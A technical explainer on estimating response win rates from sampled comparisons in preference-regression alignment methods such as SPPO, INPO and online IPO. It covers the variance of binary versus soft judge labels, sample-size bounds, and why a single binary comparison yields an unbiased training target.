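# Estimating Win Rates from Sampled Responses for Preference Regression

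## What is being estimated, and why does training need it?

Preference regression trains a language model on comparative judgements. For a given prompt, it raises the probability of responses that would beat most of the model's own responses and lowers the probability of those that would lose. The size of each change depends on the response's win rate, which is how often it wins, averaged over every response the model could produce. Even one prompt has too many possible responses to list, so practitioners estimate the win rate from a handful of sampled responses and a judge's verdicts on them.

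The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses scores instead. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of responses, fit a reward model that gives each response a single score, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. The reward model typically has the Bradley-Terry form, in which the probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores.

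### Why a single score can fail

The alternative starts from the preference function P(y ≻ y′ | x), where x is the prompt and y and y′ are two responses to it. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) interpret it as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. The probabilities for the two orders sum to one, so a response compared with itself gets one half. A preference model takes both responses as input and is trained to estimate this probability.

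Suppose three annotators rank three answers to a prompt asking for an explanation of inflation, where A is short, B is detailed and C is funny. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so P(A ≻ B) = P(B ≻ C) = P(C ≻ A) = 2/3. The mathematical tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano et al., 2026) uses the same pattern of rankings to show where the Bradley-Terry model fails. Odds multiply under that model, so if A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A must beat C at 4 to 1, or 80% of the time, but here A beats C only a third of the time.

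A different scoring formula would not help, because no scores can satisfy A > B > C > A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, leaving exact ties aside, scores that agree with every majority verdict exist if and only if the preferences contain no such cycle. They also show that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows, if people's rankings are independent draws from a random model in which no response is too dominant. Real judgements may well be more orderly than this model assumes.

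In measurements on automated judges, the effect is more modest. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two language models, both now old, compare the answers of three systems at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were cyclic on about 4% to 8% of instructions, and those of the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo were cyclic on 21% to 23%. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was highest for three systems of similar quality, which is probably the case closest to several samples from one model. Some of these cycles arose because the judge was sensitive to the order of the answers. When the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 systems they compared.

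So cycles alone are a limited reason to give up scores, at least with a good judge. Munos and colleagues give another reason. They prove that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores reproduce each response's average win rate against the policy that supplied the training pairs (a "policy" is a language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses). But the scores can be wrong about individual pairs, and when they are, a different policy would have led to different scores. A reward model can therefore become less accurate as training changes the policy. Ideally, a preference model does not depend on the policy in this way, because it takes both responses as input, though with limited data it too will be more reliable on text like its training data.

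### The win rate and the equilibrium

The win rate of a response y against a policy π is the average of the preference function over opponents y′ drawn from that policy:

P(y ≻ π | x) = E over y′ ~ π(· | x) of P(y ≻ y′ | x).

Suppose a policy answers the inflation prompt with A half of the time and with B and C a quarter of the time each. Half of response C's comparisons are against A, and it wins two thirds of those. A quarter are against B, and it wins one third of those. The remaining quarter are against C itself, and each counts as half a win. C's win rate is therefore 0.542. The same calculation gives 0.5 for A and 0.458 for B. The win rate depends on the policy as well as the response, so C would have a low win rate against a policy that mostly wrote B.

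Averaging again over responses from a second policy gives the win rate of one policy against another. This defines a game in which each player chooses a policy and receives its probability of winning, so the two payoffs always sum to one. A Nash equilibrium is a policy that no other policy beats more than half of the time. In the inflation example, it produces A, B and C with probability one third each. Liu and colleagues show that, again leaving ties aside, an equilibrium that always gives the same response exists only when that response beats every other response by a majority.

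Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium mixture is a better aim than the highest score when people disagree. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size have conflicting tastes. The score-maximising policy always gives the same response, and a tiny change in group sizes switches it to a different one, whereas the equilibrium mixture shifts only slightly. Users may not want a model that mixes its answers this way, however, and the argument is weak for prompts with one clearly best response.

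A policy's win rate is the average of its responses' win rates, so a policy is an equilibrium exactly when no single response has a win rate above one half against it. Training needs these win rates because the policy should produce responses with higher win rates more often.

### From win rate to regression target

The multiplicative-weights update turns that observation into an algorithm. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, take it from earlier work by Freund and Schapire on repeated games. If πₜ is the current policy, the next one is

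πₜ₊₁(y | x) = πₜ(y | x) · exp(η · P(y ≻ πₜ | x)) / Z(x).

The update multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows with its win rate. The step size η sets how strongly the factor depends on the win rate. Dividing by the partition function Z(x), the sum of all the numerators for the prompt, makes the new probabilities add to one. In the example, an update with η = 1 raises C from 25% to 26.1%, lowers B from 25% to 24.0%, and leaves A almost exactly at 50%. If the update is repeated with exact win rates and suitable step sizes, the average of the successive policies approaches the equilibrium.

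Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) interpret the same update in another way in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, which re-implements a related method called Direct Nash Optimization. In their interpretation, the new policy maximises its win rate against the old policy minus a penalty for moving away from it. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, multiplied by 1/η, so a larger step size η means a weaker penalty.

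For a table of three responses the update is simple arithmetic. A language model has no such table: its probabilities all come from shared parameters, and nobody can set one response's probability by hand. Taking logarithms puts the update into a form that gradient training can use:

log [πₜ₊₁(y | x) / πₜ(y | x)] = η · P(y ≻ πₜ | x) − log Z(x).

The left side is the log-ratio, which measures how much the response's probability has changed and is positive if the response has become more likely. A trainer can compute it for any response by running the response through the old and the new model. The right side is the regression target, the number that the log-ratio should match. In the example, log Z is 0.5004, so the target for C is 0.542 − 0.500, or about 0.04, and the target for B is about −0.04. Training then becomes an ordinary least-squares problem of adjusting the parameters to bring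 the log-ratios of sampled responses as close as possible to their targets.

The right side is hard to compute because both P(y ≻ πₜ | x) and Z(x) are sums over all possible responses. Tsai and colleagues describe the expectation in the win rate as the main obstacle to running the exact algorithm.

### One round of Self-Play Preference Optimization

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), the method of Wu and colleagues, deals with the obstacle by sampling. Their main experiments started from two small open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and ran three rounds of training, each on a different third of about 60,000 prompts.

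A round begins with the current policy writing K responses to every prompt; the experiments used K = 5. A preference model then compares the responses with one another. The researchers chose PairRM, which has only 0.4 billion parameters and which outputs a number for each pair that converts directly into a probability. For each response they average these probabilities over all K samples:

P̂(yᵢ ≻ πₜ | x) = (1/K) · Σₖ P(yᵢ ≻ yₖ | x).

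The sum includes the response's comparison with itself, which contributes one half, so each response has K − 1 real opponents. If a response beats its four opponents with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, its estimated win rate is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5)/5 = 0.7.

The next step is to choose which responses to train on. The algorithm allows all K, but in their experiments Wu and colleagues kept two per prompt, those with the highest and lowest average PairRM scores, to match the pairs that competing methods use. The last step is to fit the model. SPPO replaces log Z(x) with the constant η/2, so the target becomes η · (P̂ − 1/2), and training minimises the squared difference between this target and the log-ratio. A response that wins exactly half of its comparisons has a target of zero, so its probability should stay the same. The fitted model then generates the responses for the next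 round.

The experiments set η to 1,000, so the response with an estimated win rate of 0.7 has a target of 200. Reaching that target would multiply the response's probability by e²⁰⁰, so the target is probably better understood as the direction and strength of the update than as a value the model reaches in one round. η also multiplies errors in the estimated win rate, so an error of 0.05 shifts the target by 50.

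After three rounds, the Mistral model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 17.1% to 28.5%. This win rate compares the model's answers with those of one fixed system, GPT-4-Turbo, and adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers, so it is different from the win rate used in the algorithm.

### What the judge returns

The formula for P̂ assumes that the judge supplies the preference function itself. Judges often return less. Take the comparison of A with B in the inflation example, where the true value is 2/3, and suppose the judge is otherwise faultless:

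| Kind of label | Verdict on A against B | Average over many repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled binary | 1 two times in three, otherwise 0 | 2/3 |
| Thresholded | 1 every time | 1 |
| Soft | 2/3 every time | 2/3 |

A sampled binary label comes from one randomly drawn annotator. Wu and colleagues define their judge as a source of such labels, zeros and ones whose mean is the preference function, although their experiments used soft labels from PairRM. A thresholded label comes from a judge that always picks the response it prefers, however slight the preference.

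The same language model can supply more than one kind of verdict. Xu and colleagues get soft verdicts by reading the probabilities that the judge assigns to the two tokens standing for the two answers, and averaging over both orders of presentation. If they had recorded only the more probable token, the verdicts would have been thresholded labels.

A single verdict looks the same whether the label was sampled or thresholded, so the difference is easy to miss. Sampled labels are noisy but correct on average, whereas thresholded labels generally have the wrong average even when they have no noise. In the example, thresholded labels would give C a win rate of 0.625 instead of the true 0.542, and B 0.375 instead of 0.458, which triples both distances from one half. Comparing C with more opponents would not lower its figure, because thresholding has in effect replaced the preference function with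 one in which every majority is unanimous.

Even if the probability for every pair is accurate, the estimate can be wrong because there are few opponents. If none of the four opponents is an A, response C will look worse than it is. Sampled binary labels add a second error because each verdict is random, so C may also lose to an A that most annotators would have ranked below it. More comparisons reduce both errors.

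A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the win rate under the preference model, but it does not correct errors in that model. Developers fit preference models to people's recorded choices, and Munos and colleagues show that in the ideal case the fitted probability equals the share of people who prefer the response. Actual models fall short of this. Wu and colleagues suspect that PairRM favours long answers, and they think a competing method's late gains, as judged by PairRM, came from exploiting this bias.

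Whoever runs the training directly controls only two of these things: the number of responses to sample and, when there are many judges, the kind of label to record. How many samples does the estimate need, and which labels should it average?

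## How precise is a win rate estimated from K responses?

Wu and colleagues used K = 5, which gives a coarse estimate. With four opponents and sampled binary labels, a response's share of wins can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A response whose true win rate is 0.6 wins three or four of these comparisons slightly less than half the time. It wins exactly two about 35% of the time, and one or none about 18% of the time, in which case training lowers the response's probability when it should raise it.

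### Two sources of variance

Take one response y and m opponents drawn independently from the policy, where m = K − 1. Let P stand for P(y ≻ y′ | x), which differs from one opponent to the next, and let p be its average over the policy, which is the true win rate. Each binary label depends on two random steps, the draw of the opponent and then the verdict. Over both steps together the label is 1 with probability p, so it behaves like the toss of a biased coin and has variance p(1 − p). Averaging m independent labels divides the variance by m:

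Var(mean of m binary labels) = p(1 − p) / m.

*Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) bases its analysis on the same equivalence between comparing a response with a random opponent and tossing a coin. The variance of the estimated win rate depends on the response only through its true win rate p, so it is the same for a response that beats every opponent 60% of the time as for one that always beats 60% of its opponents and always loses to the rest.

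Soft labels do distinguish these two cases. The law of total variance, a standard identity, splits the variance of a single binary label in two:

p(1 − p) = Var(P) + E[P(1 − P)].

The first term is the noise from sampling opponents, and it measures how much y's chance of winning differs between them. The second term is the average randomness of the verdict once the opponent is known. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance of benchmark scores in the same way, with questions in place of opponents and the model's randomly sampled answers in place of verdicts. A soft label is P itself, so the second term is zero and the mean of m soft labels has variance Var(P)/m, assuming the judge's probabilities are correct.

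Suppose y beats half of the policy's responses with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3, so its win rate is 0.6. A binary label then has variance 0.24, of which 0.09 comes from differences between the responses and (0.09 + 0.21)/2 = 0.15 comes from randomness in the verdicts. A soft label has variance 0.09 because it removes the randomness in the verdicts. Averaging four soft labels reduces the variance to 0.0225, which would take about 11 binary labels.

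With soft labels, the estimate still depends on which opponents are drawn. The soft average falls below one half if three or more of the four opponents come from the harder half, which happens 31% of the time. The binary average falls below one half only 18% of the time, and is often exactly one half. But the soft errors are smaller, and in four out of five cases where the soft average falls below one half, it is 0.45, close to neutral.

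### What a soft label is worth

In general, one soft comparison gives the same precision as p(1 − p)/Var(P) binary ones. If every P is 0 or 1, soft labels have no advantage because the verdicts have no randomness to remove. If every P is equal, a single soft comparison gives the win rate exactly, while binary labels are still random verdicts that need averaging.

Miller works out a case in between, in which the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The two terms are then 1/12 and 1/6, so using probabilities removes two thirds of the variance, and one soft label is as precise as the average of three binary ones. The reduction is larger when preferences are mild. In the inflation example, no response beats another by more than two to one, and the variance for response C is 0.019 with soft labels and 0.248 with binary ones, a ratio of 13.

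Thresholded labels have no randomness in the verdict either, but they can increase the variance. For the response that wins with probability 0.9 or 0.3, thresholding turns these values into 1 and 0. This raises the variance to 0.25, slightly more than that of sampled binary labels, and moves the average from 0.6 to 0.5. Miller similarly warns that setting a model's sampling temperature to zero on a benchmark, so that it always gives its most probable answer, can triple the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4 and shift the average score.

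Labels can also lie between binary and soft. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines a soft label as any estimate of the true preference probability, such as the share of M annotators who chose the response. With M independent votes on each of m opponents, the variance is

(Var(P) + E[P(1 − P)]/M) / m.

Adding opponents shrinks both terms, while adding votes per opponent shrinks only the second, so for the same number of verdicts, new opponents never give a higher variance than repeated votes. In the example, four opponents with one vote each give a variance of 0.06, compared with 0.0825 for two opponents with two votes each. Repeated votes make sense mainly when a response costs more to generate than to judge.

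Preference regression needs only one verdict per opponent because its target, the win rate, is an average of probabilities. One verdict would not be enough to estimate how much better one option is than another. Aiyer and Shao (2026) study that problem for rankings of language models in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* In their setting, each combination of user and task has its own Bradley-Terry scores. If one user in three strongly prefers model A and the other two mildly prefer model B, A can have the higher average score and still lose most comparisons. Single verdicts from any number of users would show only that A loses. Aiyer and Shao prove that ranking models by average score requires repeated comparisons by the same user on the same task, and that the number of repeats must grow with the logarithm of 1/gap, where the gap is the smallest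 difference between two models' average scores.

### How many opponents for a given precision

The standard error, the square root of the variance, measures the typical size of the error. For binary labels, it is largest when p is one half. The table gives this worst case and the soft-label standard error for the response that wins with probability 0.9 or 0.3.

| Responses K | Opponents m | Binary labels, worst case | Soft labels, example |
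|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 64 | 63 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The typical standard error is close to the maximum, which occurs at a win rate of one half. A policy's responses win exactly half of their comparisons with one another on average, so many of them have win rates near one half. Even at p = 0.7, the binary standard error for K = 5 is 0.23, compared with a maximum of 0.25. Soft labels have the same maximum, reached when the judge is certain about every pair and y beats half of its opponents.

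Wu and colleagues count each response as half a win against itself, which pulls every estimate towards one half and multiplies the standard error by (K − 1)/K. For K = 5, the soft-label standard error in the table falls from 0.15 to 0.12. With their step size of η = 1,000, the standard error of the regression target is still 120, which is larger than the exact target of 100 for a win rate of 0.6.

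A standard error describes typical misses. For a guarantee, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that an average of m independent values between 0 and 1 misses its expectation by at least ε:

Pr(|estimate − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2mε²).

If we set the right side to 0.05 and solve for m, we get about 1.84/ε². Estimating the win rate to within ±0.1 with 95% confidence therefore takes about 185 opponents, and estimating it to within ±0.05 takes about 738. Halving the margin quadruples the number of opponents because the error shrinks only with the square root of m.

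These counts are cautious because the inequality holds for every distribution and sample size. The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side, which Miller recommends for benchmarks, relies on averages being roughly normally distributed. With the largest possible variance, it requires 97 opponents for ±0.1 and 385 for ±0.05. The soft labels in the example vary less and need only 35 for ±0.1. Hoeffding's inequality does not account for that smaller variance, but it requires fewer opponents if the judge's probabilities are known to stay within a narrower range. If they always lie between 0.2 and 0.8, the count for ±0.1 falls from 185 to 67.

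Each response needs more opponents if every estimate in a group must meet the margin at once. Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015) use Hoeffding's inequality for this kind of joint guarantee in *Sparse Dueling Bandits*, allowing each of n estimates only a small share of the total failure probability. If all five win rates in a group must be within ±0.1 with 95% confidence, each response needs about 265 opponents. A round-robin, in which the sampled responses serve as one another's opponents, would take about 500 responses because every new response adds another estimate that could fail.

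### Telling two responses apart

Training may need only the order of the responses. Wu and colleagues, for example, keep the responses with the highest and lowest average scores. Suppose two responses have win rates that differ by Δ, and each is compared with its own m random opponents, with binary verdicts. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the difference, bounds the chance of the wrong order by exp(−mΔ²). For 95% confidence, each response then needs about 3/Δ² opponents, which is 75 for a gap of 0.2, 300 for a gap of 0.1 and about 1,200 for a gap of 0.05. The normal approximation reduces these numbers by a little more than half.

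Statisticians have studied this problem as dueling bandits, in which a learner chooses pairs of items and receives a noisy binary verdict on each pair. An item's Borda score is its probability of beating a randomly chosen other item. The win rate against a fixed policy is a Borda score with opponents weighted by their probability under that policy, so the dueling-bandit results apply as long as the policy stays fixed.

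Their main lesson is that clever pairing cannot avoid the dependence on 1/Δ² in general. Jamieson and colleagues prove a lower bound for any method that finds the item with the highest Borda score with error probability at most δ, when every pairwise probability lies between 3/8 and 5/8. On average such a method needs at least

(1/90) · log(1/(2δ)) · Σ 1/(s₁ − sᵢ)²

comparisons, where s₁ is the best score and the sum runs over the other items. Comparing items with random opponents and counting wins matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. The bound is useful for its form more than for its numbers. For five items in which the best leads the rest by 0.1, it requires only about ten comparisons, far below what any known method would need.

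Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, analyse a design closer to a round-robin. The researcher fixes the comparisons in advance and ranks items by their number of wins. Let Δ be the gap in win rate between the last item included in the top group and the first one left out. If each of n items takes part in about N comparisons, counting wins reliably identifies the top items when Δ is at least 8√(log n/N). No method is reliable when Δ is below √(log n/N)/7. *Efficient and Accurate Top-K Recovery from Choice Data* (2022) restates the result as a requirement of order n log n/Δ² comparisons in total.

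For a round-robin of eight responses with one binary verdict per pair, the upper threshold is about 4, which is larger than any possible gap, so the guarantee never applies. The lower threshold is about 0.07. At that gap, for every method there is some preference function that makes it choose the wrong top set at least one time in seven. These thresholds concern only scores within the group of eight, and a response can rank first there and still have an ordinary win rate against the policy as a whole.

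Assuming a scoring model doesn't help much either. Heckel and colleagues prove that when pairwise probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, even a correct Bradley-Terry assumption reduces the number of comparisons needed by at most a logarithmic factor. Their adaptive method stops comparing an item once its place in the ranking is clear. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) tests this method against plain counting on two datasets, using between 8 and 256 comparisons and treating scores from 4,096 comparisons as the truth. The two methods were almost equally accurate, but the adaptive one left many pairs unresolved. In these tests, a language model compared data features by how interesting they were, so the result may not apply to comparisons of responses.

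### Why errors within a group move together

The formulas so far treat one response at a time. In a round-robin, the estimates are not independent, because the responses share opponents and each comparison scores two responses. If yᵢ beats yⱼ, the estimate for yᵢ goes up and the estimate for yⱼ goes down.

Heckel and colleagues note that the Borda scores of n items always add up to n/2. The estimated win rates in a round-robin therefore average exactly one half, however good the group is. Suppose the policy writes five strong responses with true win rates of 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.55. Their true average is 0.62, but the estimates must average 0.50, so they are too low by 0.12 on average. More annotators would not correct this, because the error comes from comparing the responses with unusually good opponents.

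The preference function can be split to separate the shared error from the rest. Let g(y) be a response's win rate minus one half. Then

P(yᵢ ≻ yⱼ) = 1/2 + g(yᵢ) − g(yⱼ) + r(yᵢ, yⱼ),

where r is whatever the two win rates do not explain, such as a response's special advantage over one kind of opponent. For any given response, r averages to zero over the policy. With soft labels, the error in yᵢ's estimate is then the average of r over its opponents minus the average of g over its opponents. Binary labels add the randomness of the verdicts. For two responses in the same group, working through the terms gives the covariance of their errors as

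[(K − 2) · Var(g) − Var(r) − E[P(1 − P)]] / (K − 1)²,

without the last term in the numerator if the labels are soft. The positive part comes from the K − 2 opponents that the two responses share. The negative part comes from their comparison with each other. It dominates when K = 2, where the two estimates are mirror images, and in larger groups the shared opponents usually matter more.

Shared opponents make it easier to rank two responses, because a strong set of opponents lowers both estimated win rates and most of that error cancels in the difference. If r is zero for every pair, soft labels put the group in the correct order, however small it is. But in the inflation example, the preferences form a cycle and r is larger than the differences in g, so sharing opponents helps little.

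Benchmarks give some evidence of the possible gain. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates the smallest statistically significant difference between two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. It is about 11 percentage points if the two scores are treated as independent, and 8 if the models are compared problem by problem, which corresponds to using shared opponents. If each model's score on a problem is also averaged over many attempts, which corresponds to using soft labels, the difference falls to between 2 and 4 points. Across many benchmarks, Wang finds that the randomness of a model's answers usually outweighs the variation between questions. If verdicts on responses behave similarly, soft labels would help a lot, but preference models may be more decisive than this analogy suggests.

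The overlap also limits how much information a round-robin contains. A round-robin of 64 responses has 2,016 comparisons, but they come from only 64 independent draws. Statisticians call an average over all pairs from one sample a U-statistic. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) scores each sampled response in a group and subtracts the group's average score. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves that the resulting training gradient is a U-statistic.

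The same is true of preference regression at the start of a round, provided that training uses all K responses. Each pair then contributes P(yᵢ ≻ yⱼ) − 1/2, multiplied by the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. The Hoeffding decomposition, which Zhou and colleagues use, separates the noise in such an average into two uncorrelated parts, and its variance has the form

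a/K + b/(K(K − 1)).

The first part comes from which responses the policy happened to write. The second comes from how particular responses match up. The randomness of binary verdicts adds only to the second part, because each pair has its own independent verdict. Going from 8 responses to 16 halves the first part and removes about 77% of the second. Soft labels therefore lose much of their advantage for the training update as a whole when groups are large, but for estimating a single response's win rate, a soft label is still worth the same number of binary labels at every K. The decomposition does not cover the experiments of Wu and colleagues, who trained on only two of the five responses.

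## Can one binary comparison stand in for the win rate?

Estimating one response's win rate to within ±0.1 can take a hundred opponents or more. Training can use less precise estimates because it fits one model to thousands of targets at once, and errors in different targets can cancel. Under a squared-error loss, training with one sampled opponent and one binary label per prompt leads, on average, to the same best fit as training with exact win rates, though the gradient is noisier.

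### Why noisy targets leave the best fit unchanged

Suppose a model predicts a number f(y) for each response, and the correct target is t(y). The trainer has only a noisy target T, which equals t(y) on average for each response. The expected squared error then splits in two:

E[(f(y) − T)²] = E[(f(y) − t(y))²] + E[Var(T | y)].

The cross term is zero because the noise averages to zero for every response. The second part does not depend on f, so the function that best fits the correct targets also best fits the noisy ones. This holds even if the model is too limited to fit either set exactly.

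In SPPO, the correct target is η · (win rate − 1/2). Suppose the trainer samples one opponent from the policy and asks one random annotator to compare the two responses. Let the label I be 1 if the response beats the opponent and 0 otherwise. Averaged over both random draws, η · (I − 1/2) equals the correct target. For a win rate of 0.6 and η = 1, this noisy target is 0.5 in 60% of cases and −0.5 in 40%. A prediction f has an expected squared error of (f − 0.1)² + 0.24, which is smallest at the correct value of 0.1. Averaging over four opponents would reduce the 0.24 to 0.06 without moving the minimum.

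A language model rarely writes the same long response twice, so there are never enough labels on one response to average. Training averages over labels on different responses instead, because they all update the same parameters. If answers that include an example win 60% of their comparisons, thousands of labels on different prompts push the model towards including examples by roughly the right amount.

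### From two win rates to a constant target

The target for a single response still needs a value for log Z. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, remove both log Z and the win rate from the loss by training on pairs. Their method, INPO, starts from the same exact update as SPPO. Let ρ(y) be the log-ratio of response y, and let p(y) be its win rate against the current policy πₜ. The update requires ρ(y) = η · p(y) − log Z. Subtracting the same equation for a second response y′ cancels log Z, which depends only on the prompt:

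ρ(y) − ρ(y′) = η · [p(y) − p(y′)].

INPO also pulls the model towards a fixed reference policy, usually the model training started from. It does this by measuring the log-ratio against a blend of the reference policy and πₜ instead of πₜ alone. The right side and the rest of the derivation stay the same.

The loss is the average squared difference between the two sides when y and y′ are independent draws from πₜ:

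L = E[(ρ(y) − ρ(y′) − η · [p(y) − p(y′)])²].

Expanding the square gives three terms. The first, E[(ρ(y) − ρ(y′))²], contains no win rates. The last contains only win rates, so it is a constant that training cannot change. The win rates therefore affect training only through the middle term, which is −2η times

E[(ρ(y) − ρ(y′)) · (p(y) − p(y′))].

Because y and y′ are independent draws from the same policy, multiplying out gives 2E[ρ(y)p(y)] − 2E[ρ(y)]E[p(y)]. A policy wins half of its comparisons with itself, so E[p(y)] is 1/2, and the expression becomes E[(2p(y) − 1) · ρ(y)].

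Now replace the difference in win rates with the label I, which is 1 if y beats y′ and 0 otherwise. For a fixed y, the label averages p(y) over opponents and verdicts. For a fixed y′, it averages 1 − p(y′). Therefore

E[(ρ(y) − ρ(y′)) · I] = E[ρ(y)p(y)] − E[ρ(y′)(1 − p(y′))] = E[(2p(y) − 1) · ρ(y)],

which is the same as before. The loss with target η · I thus equals the loss with exact win rates plus a constant, for every policy the model could represent.

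This version has a target of η when the first response wins and 0 when the second one wins. But the order within a pair is arbitrary, so the trainer can enter each comparison twice, once with the winner first and once with the loser first. If h is the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's, the average of the two squared errors is

½ · [(h − η)² + h²] = (h − η/2)² + η²/4.

The final loss is therefore (h − η/2)², with the same target for every pair. Zhang and colleagues write the target as 1/(2η) because their η is the inverse of the step size.

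Estimating the winner's win rate as 1 and the loser's as 0 would give a target of η and double the update. Both estimates come from one comparison, so both reflect the strength of y and the weakness of y′, and their difference counts each of these twice. Wu and colleagues write the target of a competing pairwise method as η, which amounts to running that method with twice the step size.

### Single pairs can point the wrong way

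INPO's replacement follows an earlier one by Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), who used it for Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They call the equality "not completely trivial" because the label for a given pair does not average to the difference in win rates.

In the inflation example, B beats C in two thirds of direct comparisons, but C has the higher win rate against a policy that writes A half of the time. A comparison of B with C therefore pushes in the wrong direction more often than not, but comparisons of the other pairs correct this. Two draws from the policy give B and C one time in eight, and A and B or A and C one time in four each. The least-squares fit to all these comparisons raises C by 0.042η relative to A and lowers B by the same amount, exactly the same changes that the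 true win rates give.

The correction works in general because of the term r, the part of a pairwise preference that the two win rates do not explain. A difference of log-ratios is one number for y minus one number for y′. Since r averages to zero over the opponents of every response, it is uncorrelated with any such difference and acts as extra noise. The added constant can be written out in full. The expected loss with target η/2 is

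L + η² · (E[r²] + E[P(1 − P)]),

where P is the preference function for the pair. The first part of the constant comes from particular match-ups and the second from random verdicts.

IPO, INPO and online IPO all use the target η/2. They differ in where the pairs come from and in what the log-ratio measures.

| Method | Source of both responses | Log-ratio measured against | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
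| IPO | The fixed policy behind a dataset | Reference policy | Best reply to the dataset's policy, with a KL penalty |
| Online IPO | The current policy at every gradient step | Reference policy | Equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty |
| INPO | The current policy at the start of each round | Blend of reference and current policy | Next policy in a sequence that approaches such an equilibrium |

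The KL term in the table penalizes distance from the reference policy. IPO by itself trains against a fixed opponent, so it does not aim at an equilibrium. Online IPO changes this just by drawing fresh pairs from the current policy. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove that its expected gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of self-play, in which a policy improves its win rate against a copy of itself.

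*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends the constant target to games with several opponents. The paper gives the target as 1/(2η), but its update multiplies the win rate by η, so the value consistent with the update is η/2.

### What the replacement requires

First, y and y′ must be independent draws from the policy whose win rates are being estimated. Zhang and colleagues call this sampling "crucial", and the derivation uses it twice, to give both responses the same distribution and to set the average win rate to one half. In their experiments, however, they generated eight responses per prompt, ran a small tournament, and trained on the best against the worst. This departs from independent sampling and may introduce bias.

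Starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model, INPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 32.8% for SPPO. But the two methods also differed in their reference policy and step size, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of replacing the win rate with one binary comparison.

The online IPO experiment followed the theory more closely. Calandriello and colleagues trained a summarisation model with 770 million parameters, drawing two new summaries per prompt at each step. With PaLM 2 as the judge, online IPO's summaries won 62% of comparisons against Nash-MD-PG, a self-play method that uses the preference as a reward, and 79% against standard reinforcement learning. The experiment covered only one task and a small model, but it shows that a single pair per prompt can be enough for useful training.

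The second requirement is that the labels for each pair average to the preference function. Sampled binary labels and soft labels meet this requirement, but thresholded labels do not. Calandriello and colleagues used soft labels by counting each pair in both orders and weighting each order by its probability under the preference model. With a squared loss, this is equivalent to a target of η · (P − 1/2) for the first response minus the second.

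The loss must also be a squared error. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method based on the Bradley-Terry model, applies a logarithmic loss to the same difference of log-ratios. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses and annotators prefer one of them two thirds of the time. Online IPO converges to a difference of η/6 (about 0.17η), which is η times the difference in win rates. DPO converges to η times the log-odds, or about 0.69η. Calandriello and colleagues prove that with two responses, the online versions of the two methods agree only when the preference is exactly even.

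Finally, there must be enough prompts for the noise to average out, and the policy must sometimes generate the responses that matter. The second condition can be hard to meet. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* that INPO can need exponentially many samples when regularization towards the reference policy is weak.

### The price is a noisier gradient

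At the start of a round the new policy equals the old one, so every log-ratio is zero if INPO's reference policy is left aside. The gradient of the loss for one pair is then

−η · [∇ log π(winner | x) − ∇ log π(loser | x)].

A training step moves against this gradient, making the winner more likely and the loser less likely. The weight is η whether annotators are unanimous or almost evenly split. The strength of a preference affects training only through how often each response wins.

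If y beats y′ with probability P, a single comparison gives a weight of +η when y wins and −η when it loses. Over repeated comparisons, the weight averages 2η(P − 1/2), with a standard deviation of 2η√(P(1 − P)). For P = 0.6, the average is 0.2η and the standard deviation is 0.98η, so the noise in one comparison is about five times the signal.

Averaging over N independent pairs divides the noise by √N. If 20,000 pairs, about one per prompt in a round of SPPO, all bear equally on a general tendency of the model, the noise from verdicts falls to about 0.007η, far below the signal of 0.2η. If only 20 pairs bear on a narrower behaviour, the noise is still about 0.22η, roughly as large as the signal. A model trained on single comparisons should therefore learn general tendencies much more reliably than it learns how to respond to rare kinds of prompt.

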